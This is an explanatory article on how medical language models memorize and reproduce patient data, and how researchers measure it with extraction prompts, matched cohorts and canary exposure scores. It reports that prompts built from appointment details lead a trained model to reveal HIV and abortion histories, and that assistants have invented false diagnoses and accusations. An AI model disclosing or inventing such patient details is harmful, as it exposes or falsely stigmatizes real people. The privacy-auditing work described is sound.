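# How a medical assistant should act when it may be recalling identifiable patient details

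## What does it mean for a medical assistant to recall a patient?

Medical assistants built on large language models answer health questions, draft letters and summarize charts for both patients and clinicians. Developers often adapt these models by training them on clinical notes, which doctors and nurses write about each visit. The notes contain much that textbooks leave out, such as how doctors treat the same person over several years. They also contain many private facts about real people, and a model can store some of those facts and reproduce them later.

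Suppose a receptionist at a family practice asks an assistant to draft a follow-up letter to Maria Keller (a fictional name). The receptionist enters Ms. Keller's name, date of birth, last visit date and doctor's name, along with the location of the practice. The draft reminds Ms. Keller to keep taking her HIV medication. The receptionist had not mentioned HIV, and the assistant had no access to Ms. Keller's chart.

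Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, gave the same five details to a model they had trained on 378,035 identifiable notes from American family practices. The notes it generated disclosed HIV and abortion histories far more accurately than chance. Anyone holding an appointment reminder may know all five details. The letter to Ms. Keller is an extrapolation, because the study used a research model that continued notes, with no chat training and no product built around it. Chat training might suppress this kind of output, but Ronaghi and colleagues point out that it might also make a model more responsive to people looking for private facts.

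### From next-word prediction to recall

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough training, the weights assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may be more likely than "moon".

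A text can usually continue in many plausible ways, but training sometimes makes one continuation almost certain. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and took the most likely token at every step, the model reproduced the first Harry Potter novel word for word from there. The same can happen with a clinical note. Its opening lines, with a name, a birth date and a visit date, identify one patient. If the same history repeatedly followed those lines in training, it becomes the most likely continuation. Such repetition occurs because clinicians copy text from one visit's note into the next. Ronaghi and colleagues single out this habit as a risk, since models memorize duplicated passages more readily.

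Memorization is a model's storing of specific training text or facts so that it can produce them again. Memorized details are stored in the model's weights, but nobody can yet locate one patient's history there. People can observe only the model's output. Recall is an output in which the model produces a memorized detail about a particular patient. Extraction is prompting a model to output memorized training data, which is how researchers and attackers find out what it has stored. Recall can also happen when nobody is attempting extraction, as it did with the receptionist. A model may also have memorized a passage that users of the finished product never see because the software around the model filters it out.

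### Four sources of a patient detail

If Ms. Keller does have HIV, the assistant could have got there by several routes, and only one of them is recall.

The most obvious source of a patient detail is the conversation. If the receptionist had pasted in a medication list, the assistant would have been repeating the list or drawing an ordinary medical conclusion from it. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) want a model to infer tuberculosis from a 36-year-old's weight loss and cough, but not from a patient's high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

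A detail can also come from a connected chart or a search tool. ChatGPT users in the United States can link their medical records and ask, for instance, how a new lab result compares with earlier ones. Software then places the relevant entries in the model's input. These entries may be out of date (a drug can stay on the list after the patient stops taking it), but someone can look them up in the records.

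The person reading an assistant's answer has no source to look up, whether the assistant is repeating memorized training data or inventing details. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening after going to the hospital with tonsillitis. An AI-generated summary in his medical record falsely said he had Type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and listed drugs and their doses. An assistant can also invent details when given only a name. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it falsely said he had murdered his children.

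Readers often cannot tell a memorized detail from an invented one, because the same procedure generates both. At each step the model produces a probable token, and the text doesn't show whether that probability came from one woman's record or from thousands of similar notes. Precise details don't settle the question. The London summary gave exact doses, but an outsider could tell it was invented from the hospital's address, 456 Care Road, Health City.

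Comparing the answer with the real record would show whether it is correct, but mostly only people who already have a right to see the record can do that. Even a correct answer doesn't prove recall. Ronaghi and colleagues restricted their training set to patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and nearly half of those patients had depression, so always answering "depression" would have been right about half the time. Only about one in a hundred had HIV, so a correct answer of "HIV" is much harder to attribute to luck.

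Clinical training data may include a dozen long notes about a patient who has no presence online, with much of the text repeated from one note to the next. A model may therefore be less likely to invent details about that patient than about other private people, for whom it usually has little data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) makes roughly the point that a model may fill in wrong attributes when its training data contain little about someone.

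Even the company that runs the system can find the question hard. In 2026 a security researcher told OpenAI that ChatGPT, in ordinary use, had produced what looked like a stranger's health data. According to Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reviewers first closed the report as not reproducible, but OpenAI later reopened it, fixed an underlying fault and paid a bounty. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data were real, but the case record on the same page includes no such confirmation. Uzonyi guesses that a fault let another user's file or session into the model's input. That would be a leak from connected data, not memorization, and from the outside it would look just like the other two.

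### How records get into training

The most direct route to recall is continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further to predict the next word in new text. Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on three passes through about a billion tokens of patient notes. The notes covered 26,948 patients from 2019 to 2025, averaging 14 per patient. Training a model to predict the notes also trains it to reproduce everything in them, including any names and dates that remain.

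Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. After fine-tuning, one general-purpose model, Llama-3-Instruct, named the right diagnosis first in 54.8% of new cases, up from 48.6%. As an unintended result, the same fine-tuned model also reproduced names, dates and places from its training records.

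The remaining route into training data is users' own chats, and company policy decides which of them are used. When OpenAI introduced a separate health space in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations held there. On July 23 it opened Health in ChatGPT to adult users across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that the company would not train its foundation models on connected medical records, Apple Health data, or conversations that used them, regardless of the user's settings.

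The promise about conversations lasted four months. Under the November 19 version of OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company still does not train foundation models on the synced records. But it may now use conversations that reference those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models unless the user turns this setting off. The setting is on by default for personal accounts, according to Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians.

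The distinction between synced records and chats protects users only partly. If a user asks what her blood test means and ChatGPT quotes the result, the result becomes part of a conversation. The notice gives no detail on whether OpenAI removes names or results before using such a conversation. It is also unclear how much a model would later recall from such chats, since Ronaghi and colleagues and Li and colleagues used research models and records from hospitals and practices.

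### Protected health information, with and without a name

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, defines protected health information (PHI) as health information tied to an identifiable person. Legal protection depends partly on who holds the information. HIPAA binds healthcare providers and insurers but typically not AI companies, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* HIPAA can therefore protect a blood test result in a hospital's files but not the same result once the patient shares it with a chatbot, even though the patient is harmed just as much if an employer or an ex-husband finds out.

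A note can still identify a patient after the name is removed. For example, a note from the only clinic in a county of 20,000 people might describe an unnamed 52-year-old man with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. About two people in the county would have the disease, and his age would probably show which one he is. Dates can also identify a patient. A neighbor who saw the ambulance on March 9 could recognize the patient from a note that gives only that date and the name of the town.

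Ronaghi and colleagues list occupation, geography, family relationships and a long medical history among the clues to a patient's identity that can remain after software removes explicit identifiers. About 36% of the patients in their training set lived in rural ZIP codes, where such clues quickly reduce the number of people a patient could be. Li and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of their model's outputs and found sensitive details that standard definitions of PHI do not cover, including histories of substance use and a death in the family.

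An assistant complicates this further because the identifier and the private fact can appear in different texts. The receptionist supplied Ms. Keller's name and the assistant supplied the HIV medication, so the sentence about the medication doesn't identify anyone by itself.

### Exact, near-exact and paraphrased recall

Suppose Ms. Keller's note contained the line "Pt missed two doses of antiretrovirals in March, restarted after counseling." Exact recall reproduces the line token for token. Researchers set a minimum length so that stock phrases do not count as matches, and both Ronaghi and colleagues and Li and colleagues look for runs of 30 consecutive tokens. This line is shorter than that, so even if a model repeated it perfectly, the test would not detect it unless the neighboring text also matched.

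Near-exact recall makes small changes, such as "Patient" for "Pt" or a semicolon for the comma. Lemley and Cooper count this as memorization too, since a model may spread its probability over several versions of a passage that differ only in punctuation or minor wording. Paraphrased recall keeps the fact but changes the wording, as in "She has HIV and has had trouble keeping up with her treatment." Staufer describes this as especially common in larger models. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases when they added looser measures of similarity in wording and meaning to their exact matching.

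Word-for-word overlap with a patient's note is a poor measure of harm. "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" is a template line that appears in many notes, and a model could copy a page of such lines without revealing anything about anyone. The paraphrase about HIV shares no long run of words with the note, but it reveals what Ms. Keller would most want to keep private.

Paraphrase is also the hardest kind to measure. Ronaghi and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to classify each generated note by whether it disclosed a given diagnosis, either by name or through symptoms or drugs. A human annotator then labeled 300 of the same notes without seeing GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 had flagged 51 of them as disclosures. The annotator disagreed with 19 of those, including 15 that GPT-5 had flagged based on symptoms alone. This mistake is easy to make because poor sleep and low mood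 appear in the notes of many people who do not have depression. Ronaghi and colleagues reviewed all 1,084 symptom-only disclosures that GPT-5 had flagged in the generated notes and overturned 890.

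## How much patient information do medical language models reproduce?

In an early study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched a clinical language model for patient details and found almost none. They wanted to know whether a hospital could safely share a model it had trained on identifiable notes. They used BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words instead of writing text, and trained it on notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified intensive-care records. To imitate identifiable notes, they invented a name for each patient and inserted it wherever a placeholder had replaced the real one.

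For each of 27,906 patients, researchers gave BERT a sentence that named the patient and left the condition blank, then ranked thousands of conditions by how well the model rated each one as a fit. They scored the rankings by AUROC, the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. BERT scored 0.61 on standard diagnosis codes. Ranking the conditions by how common they were in the database, in the same order for every patient, scored 0.93, so a list of the hospital's most common diagnoses would have been more useful than the model for guessing a patient's conditions.

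Lehman and colleagues then made the task easier. Putting the patient's name in front of every sentence in the training notes barely changed the model's score. Training only on sentences that joined a name to a condition raised the score to 0.78 on a second list of conditions, which software had extracted from the notes, but a baseline that used only each condition's frequency scored 0.93 on that list. The model also did badly on rarer conditions, where recall would be most revealing. It scored 0.57 on conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, compared with 0.79 for the baseline.

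These results offer limited reassurance about other clinical models. Only about 10% of the notes mentioned the patient's name, so few of BERT's training examples could link a name to a disease. Lehman and colleagues also tried an attack that makes the model generate text. They got mixed results and warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. By then, other researchers had recovered memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that generates text.

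Later studies used text-generating models like those behind today's assistants. These models are far larger than BERT and easier to test for recall, because a researcher can give one the opening of a note and let it continue the text, as it was trained to do.

### Continued pretraining on hospital notes

Li and colleagues tested several medical models in a study since published in *Nature Communications*. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) of a document from its training data and let it write up to 500 more. They then looked in the output for a run of at least 30 tokens that matched the real continuation.

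One of the models, Me-LLaMA, is Meta's Llama 2 trained further on medical literature and hospital notes, including MIMIC-III. It produced a matching run for 15.32% of the MIMIC-III samples, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2 without the medical training. Model size can explain only a little of this gap. Larger models memorize more, and Me-LLaMA has 13 billion weights while the Llama 2 model tested had 7 billion. But in Meditron, another family of medical models, a tenfold increase in size only about doubled the rate on clinical guidelines.

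Me-LLaMA's 15.32% doesn't measure how often the model exposed an identifiable person, because the MIMIC-III notes were already de-identified. The model was mostly reproducing clinical text without a name attached. Some of that text was probably boilerplate, which is common in hospital notes. Li and colleagues found boilerplate when they sorted 400 passages that Meditron had copied from clinical guidelines. Of these, 192 were stock disclaimers, such as a notice that a website is for education only.

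How much a model reproduces also depends on the type of document. Meditron matched only 0.25% of samples from medical research articles, barely above the 0.18% for Llama 2. Research articles vary more in wording than guidelines or hospital notes do. Earlier studies had found rates of about 0.1% for general-purpose models, and Li and colleagues suspect that uniform training text is a main reason the medical models reproduced so much more.

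### Fine-tuning on inpatient records

The Yale records test privacy more directly because Li and colleagues left the identifying details in. They fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct on the 10,000 records, then prompted it with the beginning of each one. The table shows how often the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens, before and after fine-tuning.

| Length of prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
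|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The "before" column is a baseline for matches that don't require memorization. The original model had presumably never seen Yale's private records, yet it matched 7.24% of them when given 500-token prompts. A prompt that long covers most of a page, and hospital notes often repeat information. A medication list near the top may appear again further down, where the model can copy it from the prompt. Other matches probably come from standard medical phrasing that the model had seen elsewhere.

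Subtracting the baseline leaves about 21 percentage points that appeared only after fine-tuning. This increase may not all come from memorizing individual patients, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the hospital's writing style, including paragraphs that thousands of records share. Prompting the fine-tuned model with records from patients outside its training set would show how much of the increase comes from style.

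The 50-token prompts give clearer evidence, because the original model matched none of the records and the fine-tuned model matched about one in 44. Short prompts are also the more realistic threat, since someone who already has a page of a patient's record has less left to learn.

Li and colleagues then ran a detection tool on 10,000 of the fine-tuned model's outputs and checked each hit by hand against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 instances of PHI: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. One output can contain several instances, so the number of affected patients may be much lower. Some of the names may also belong to people other than patients. The paper's example of a reproduced name is that of a doctor who signed a report, though the researchers replaced the real name with an invented one.

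The detection tool also missed some details. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 more instances of PHI. By their count, 23 of these were the patient's gender, which HIPAA's standard list of identifiers doesn't include. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definitions of PHI:

- 32 statements about which relative had supplied the medical history
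- 29 laboratory or clinical findings
- 19 histories of alcohol, tobacco or other substance use
- 9 names or locations of hospitals and physicians
- 7 medications
- 2 family traumas

The researchers chose outputs that already resembled the records, so these counts don't give a rate for all 10,000. But the counts show that a search for names and dates would miss much of what a patient might want to keep private. The 2026 experiments in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* used German clinical letters to examine a narrower risk, which is that a model will reproduce identifiers that appeared only in its fine-tuning inputs and never in the answers it was trained to give.

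Stopping training when a model is most accurate reduces memorization but doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues followed another model, Med-Llama-3, through ten passes over the Yale records. The copying rate had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving on new patients. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the copying rate was 7.53%. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the copying rate had reached 11.61%.

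The Yale figures are not an upper limit either, because Li and colleagues used ordinary continuations and did not search for the prompts that would extract the most. Changing how randomly a model picks its next token made little difference in their tests, so developers cannot easily fix the problem by adjusting that setting.

### What an outsider would need to know

Few people outside a hospital have the opening lines of a patient's record, so Ronaghi and colleagues based their prompts on facts that an acquaintance, a pharmacist or a billing clerk might know. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on notes from 192 small family practices in 44 states, then wrote prompts for six levels of prior knowledge. They checked whether the notes the model generated disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. They removed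 drugs that would reveal the diagnosis and excluded patients whose prompt would have mentioned it.

The table gives the AUROC for patients whose notes were in the training data. In this study, AUROC measures how well the generated notes separated patients who had a diagnosis from those who did not.

| What the prompt contained | Who might know it | Abortion | HIV | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
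| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | Acquaintance | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | Acquaintance | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same facts, name and some medications | Pharmacist or caregiver | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location | Billing clerk or household member | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | Holder of a leaked note fragment | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
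| Appointment details, reason for the visit and history of the complaint | Holder of a longer fragment | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

With public facts alone, the model did no better than chance. Adding a name and medications helped a little. Adding the appointment details, the same five that the receptionist entered for Ms. Keller, helped much more. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens from the patient's own records. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different visits, so the date of one appointment could lead the model to reproduce text from visits years earlier.

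The format of the prompt is a likely reason that a birth date and a doctor's name revealed more than a list of medications. The training notes begin with appointment details, so a prompt made of them looks like the start of a note the model has seen. The public facts don't form a natural opening, and Ronaghi and colleagues had to add the words "patient note:" to start the model off. The levels therefore differ in format as well as in knowledge, and a better prompt might get more from the public facts than this study did.

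Accuracy also varied widely by diagnosis. With appointment details, the AUROC for depression was 0.58, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Depression is common, and many notes contain a standard line denying it along with a dozen other symptoms. The model may have reproduced that line whether or not the patient was depressed.

### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

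A model could score well without having memorized any patient's data. Abortion histories, for instance, occur only in some groups of patients, so a model might infer one from a patient's age and sex. Ronaghi and colleagues tested for this with matched cohorts. For each diagnosis, they selected 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it, and half of each group had the diagnosis. They matched the patients on age, sex and number of notes. A model that only inferred diagnoses should do equally well on both groups.

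With public facts, the two groups scored the same, and with names and medications the gap was only about 0.02. With appointment details, the gap averaged 0.22 and was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. Subtracting those last two gaps from the scores in the table gives about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV among patients outside the training data. For these patients, the model's notes were therefore no better than chance at indicating who had HIV. This is the study's strongest evidence that the disclosures came from memorized records. Tonekaboni and colleagues have developed related tests for models trained on coded records instead of written notes.

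The matching was weaker for HIV than for abortion, and the HIV patients inside and outside the training data differed noticeably in their mix of men and women. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because Ronaghi and colleagues had closely matched patients with and without HIV on sex within the training data, so relying on sex would not have helped a model there. The samples were also small, and the plausible range for the HIV score runs from 0.70 to 0.93, which is well above chance even at the low end.

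GPT-5 also produced the first version of the answer key by reading patients' notes and labeling who had each diagnosis. An annotator then reviewed the 186 positive labels based on symptoms alone and overturned 118. Because of these corrections, the final groups are not split exactly in half. Other labels could still be wrong, though mistakes are less likely for HIV than for depression.

### How much of the copied text was private

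A single line of boilerplate is enough to count as a match, so the share of notes with a match, 95.9%, may overstate how much patient information was exposed. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore sorted the copied text, using rules to recognize section headings, lists of symptoms that the patient denied, and other standard wording. Under the appointment prompt, 36% of the memorized tokens were template text. The share was about 87.5% in the part of the note that reviews symptoms by body system. Most of the memorized text about past illnesses and the current complaint did reveal information about the patient.

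Some of the remaining 64% wasn't private either. A medical statement can apply to many people, such as one saying that the patient has come in about type 2 diabetes. Ronaghi and colleagues searched the whole training set for each copied passage and found that 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. These passages reveal little about how well the model has memorized any one person's details, but a sentence about diabetes is still a disclosure if the prompt names a patient who has it.

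By contrast, copying text between visits makes a patient's own history easier to memorize. Among the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Slightly editing the pasted text may do little to prevent memorization. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that an altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

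The amount of text a model copies is also a poor guide to how many diagnoses it reveals. When the prompt included the longest note fragment, 85.6% of the average generated note matched the patient's records, compared with 4.8% when the prompt included public facts. But the average AUROC was slightly lower than with appointment details alone. Part of the reason may be that Ronaghi and colleagues had excluded patients whose fragment mentioned the diagnosis. The remaining patients' latest visits were about something else, so a model could copy the note from such a visit almost perfectly without mentioning HIV.

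### How far the results apply to other models

Ronaghi and colleagues created unusually favorable conditions for recall. They trained their model on identifiable notes, so it could learn to connect a patient's name and birth date with a medical history. Most developers would try to remove identifying details before training. The researchers also limited the training data to patients with a sensitive diagnosis, to study the people whom disclosure would harm most.

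The length of training probably mattered too. The model's errors on its training notes fell with each of the three passes, but errors on notes from other patients rose after the first. A developer who wanted the best predictions on new notes would have stopped after one pass. Ronaghi and colleagues report leakage only after the third, so the rate after fewer passes is unknown, though the Yale experiment suggests it wouldn't be zero.

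The setup's computing requirements were quite realistic. Training took just under three days on four graphics processors, so a large hospital or a small company could produce a model that leaks in this way.

The missing chat and safety training might have suppressed some recall without necessarily erasing what the model had stored. Li and colleagues tested Meditron before and after fine-tuning it on medical questions. In the test with the most overlap, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that either one did. Those passages came from clinical guidelines, and the fine-tuning did not aim to protect privacy, so the result shows only that further training can leave memorized text in place. These experiments did not test whether recall also occurs under ordinary requests, such as a request for a letter.

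### How often a disclosure would be right

For patients in the training data, every HIV diagnosis in notes generated from appointment details was correct, as were 98% of the recorded abortions. These figures are positive predictive values, the share of positive statements that are true, and they depend heavily on how common a condition is among the people tested. Ronaghi and colleagues built their test groups so that about half the patients had the condition, but in the training data only 1% had HIV and about 8% had a history of abortion.

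The published scores allow rough estimates for the 200 patients in each group whose data the model was trained on. In the abortion group, the generated notes correctly disclosed an abortion for about 58 of the 101 patients who had had one, and wrongly reported one for 1 of the other 99. In the HIV group, they disclosed the diagnosis of about 31 of the 91 patients with HIV and made no false claim about the other 109. Many notes disclosed nothing because they didn't mention the condition or procedure at all. Only 62 of the 200 notes in the HIV group mentioned HIV, whether to report or deny a diagnosis.

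If a condition affected 1% of patients and had the same error rates as abortion, the notes for 10,000 patients would correctly disclose it for about 57 of the 100 who had it. They would also falsely report it for about 100 of the 9,900 who did not. Only 57 of the 157 positive statements would be true, so the predictive value would fall from 98% to 36% even though the error rates were the same. At the 8% rate in the actual training data, the predictive value would be about 83%.

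The HIV result is harder to convert, because no false claims among 109 patients doesn't mean that the model never makes one. A true error rate of almost 3% could still produce a clean result in a group that small. Among 10,000 patients with HIV at 1%, the notes would correctly disclose about 34 cases. The predictive value then depends on the unknown error rate:

| False claims among patients without HIV | False claims in total | Share of HIV statements that are true |
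|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 26% |
| 2.7 in 100 | 267 | 11% |

The real rate for trained-on patients may be near the top of the table, because a model that has memorized a history without HIV is less likely to add HIV to it. Confirming this would require testing the model on many more patients without HIV.

Someone who finds an appointment card usually can't tell whether that patient's notes were in the model's training data. If they weren't, the matched comparison suggests that the model's claim that the patient has HIV would be right only about as often as HIV occurs among similar patients. An employer or relative who believed the claim would usually be wrong, and the patient could still suffer for it.

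## How can recall be told apart from sound medical inference?

A model can guess correctly about a patient from medical knowledge or from that patient's own record. The difference is how well the prompt supports the guess. In an example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a cough and weight loss justify predicting tuberculosis, but a model that predicts it from knee pain may be recalling the patient's earlier record, even if the prediction is correct.

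That support can be weak or strong, so real cases are harder to sort than this pair. Tuberculosis occasionally infects the knee, for instance, so even knee pain slightly raises the odds of it.

### Six tests on a model of coded records

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records. EHRMamba2 takes in a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and lab results, with markers for the time between them, and predicts the codes that follow. It doesn't use notes, and the only demographic detail it uses is age.

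| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compared the generated codes with the patient's real later codes | Longer prompts gave closer matches, mostly of routine lab results |
| Sensitivity | Removed a sensitive condition from the prompt and counted how often the model generated it | The model often predicted the condition for some patients, with or without a medical clue |
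| Probing | Trained a small classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal representation of a record | Close to chance |
| Membership inference | Tried to work out whether a given record was in the training data | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again | Predictions stayed similar at nearby ages |
| Subpopulation | Repeated the tests for patients with very rare codes and patients over 85 | Two rare codes led to sensitive predictions; no patient over 85 exceeded the sensitivity threshold |

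The trajectory test shows that a close match with the real record can be harmless. EHRMamba2's output was closest to the real record for patients with short histories of common lab tests, most of them normal. A model can predict another normal blood count without having memorized anything about the patient.

The two rare codes in the subpopulation test were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Each code is almost a description of the category the researchers were testing for, so a model could make these predictions without recalling any patient.

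### The sensitivity test

The sensitivity test comes closest to the harm in Ms. Keller's letter. It works as follows:

1. Choose a sensitive category: infectious disease (such as HIV or hepatitis), substance abuse or mental health.
2. Take a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, and delete any code directly related to the category.
3. Have the model generate hundreds of possible continuations.
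4. Flag the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contain a code from the category.
5. Read the flagged prompt for a medical reason that would explain the prediction.

One flagged prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model generated an HIV diagnosis in over 30% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as reasonable inference because low CD8 counts are common in people with HIV. The test itself is also a clue, since doctors often count immune cells to monitor HIV. But these clues don't rule out recall, because the model could also have memorized this patient's diagnosis.

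Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterward. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the model's continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues found nothing in the prompt that pointed to it and counted this as a failure that needed further testing. The case is less clear than they suggest, because a doctor might well ask a 48-year-old who keeps falling about alcohol, and 31% is barely above the threshold.

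### Why accuracy rises with longer prompts

The next table gives the AUROC for each category.

| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The model flagged nobody when it was given only an age. With 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72% of those flags were correct, but it found only 11% of the patients who had such a condition.

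This rise could come from recall, because a longer prompt narrows the possibilities to one patient, or from ordinary medical inference, because 50 codes give a doctor more information than 10. Deleting the directly related codes still leaves indirect clues such as the CD8 count. One way to separate the two explanations is to run the same prompts for patients outside the training data, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with their matched cohorts. The published sensitivity scores for EHRMamba2 do not include that comparison.

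Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, ran the comparison on a different model trained on MIMIC-IV codes. They gave it up to 400 tokens of each patient's record and had it predict the next 100, for 3,000 patients in the training data and 3,000 outside it. Longer prompts improved accuracy in both groups, and the training patients' advantage reached only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy can therefore rise with prompt length even when a model recalls almost nothing.

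Attackers are also unlikely to use long prompts. In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the EHRMamba2 tests, argues that someone who already knows the dates and values of a dozen lab tests has little reason to attack a model for more. Her argument is less reassuring about accidental recall, because a clinic might routinely enter a long record that omits a diagnosis made elsewhere, which the model could then recall.

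### Changing the patient's age

The perturbation test is a follow-up for prompts that the sensitivity test has flagged. The researchers change a detail that helps identify the patient, such as age or a rare diagnosis, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. They then generate new continuations and count the sensitive code again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized that individual. If the prediction survives, they attribute it to a general pattern. (A passage in their appendix reverses this reading, apparently by mistake.)

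The researchers tested the method on a toy model of digit sequences, which they had programmed to produce a rare 9 whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.5%.

In tests of EHRMamba2, researchers changed only the patient's age. In the two cases they discuss in detail, the model had correctly predicted hepatitis C for one patient and alcohol abuse for another. Both predictions held at nearby ages, which suggests the model relied on general patterns. It was less likely to predict alcohol abuse at much older ages, but that could reflect real differences between age groups.

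A prediction that stays the same when the patient's age is changed is fairly weak evidence against recall. In the toy model, the researchers knew which digit triggered the memorized response and changed exactly that digit. In a real model, an unusual combination of drugs and procedures might trigger recall, and changing the age would leave that combination in place. The prediction would then stay the same and look like general medical knowledge.

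### Canaries and the exposure score

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity with a canary, an invented record or label that medical knowledge can't predict. They add it to the training data and later measure the model's recall of it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. Knowing English or finance doesn't help anyone guess those nine digits. The researchers then ranked all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to each, and the planted number came first.

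Their exposure score turns this rank into a measure of memorization:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a million candidates, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, and the scores work out as follows:

| Rank of the canary | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 − 0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 − 10.0 | about 10 |
| 500,000 | 19.9 − 18.9 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 − 19.9 | 0 |

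With each additional point, someone guessing in the model's order would need half as many guesses to reach the canary. The maximum score depends on the number of candidates, so scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable.

An exposure score of 1 is no sign of memorization, because a canary the model has never seen will land in the middle of the ranking on average. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculates that random ordering gives a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44. Luck can also produce high scores. The chance of reaching 10 is about one in a thousand, so a researcher who plants a thousand canaries should expect about one such score even if the model has memorized nothing.

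Ranking can detect memorization that never appears in the model's ordinary output. In the nine-digit experiment, the model's most likely first digit was 0, although the canary began with 2, so a user who let the model continue the sentence would not have seen the planted number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same kind of ranking on fine-tuned language models to detect slight memorization when the generated text shows none. The score also works outside language, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

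Someone has to plant canaries before training, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't use them to test it. Canaries also measure how readily a training procedure stores arbitrary facts, so they can't identify which real diagnoses a model has memorized.

### Planted labels in patient records

Stibbe and colleagues adapted canaries to coded records. They trained one model on the original records of 228,508 patients and a second, matching model on the same records with a random label, A or B, added to the end of each. They gave the second model a patient's history and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two labels. With only two candidates, exposure could only be 0 or 1, so they instead used AUROC and a score for how strongly the model preferred the correct label.

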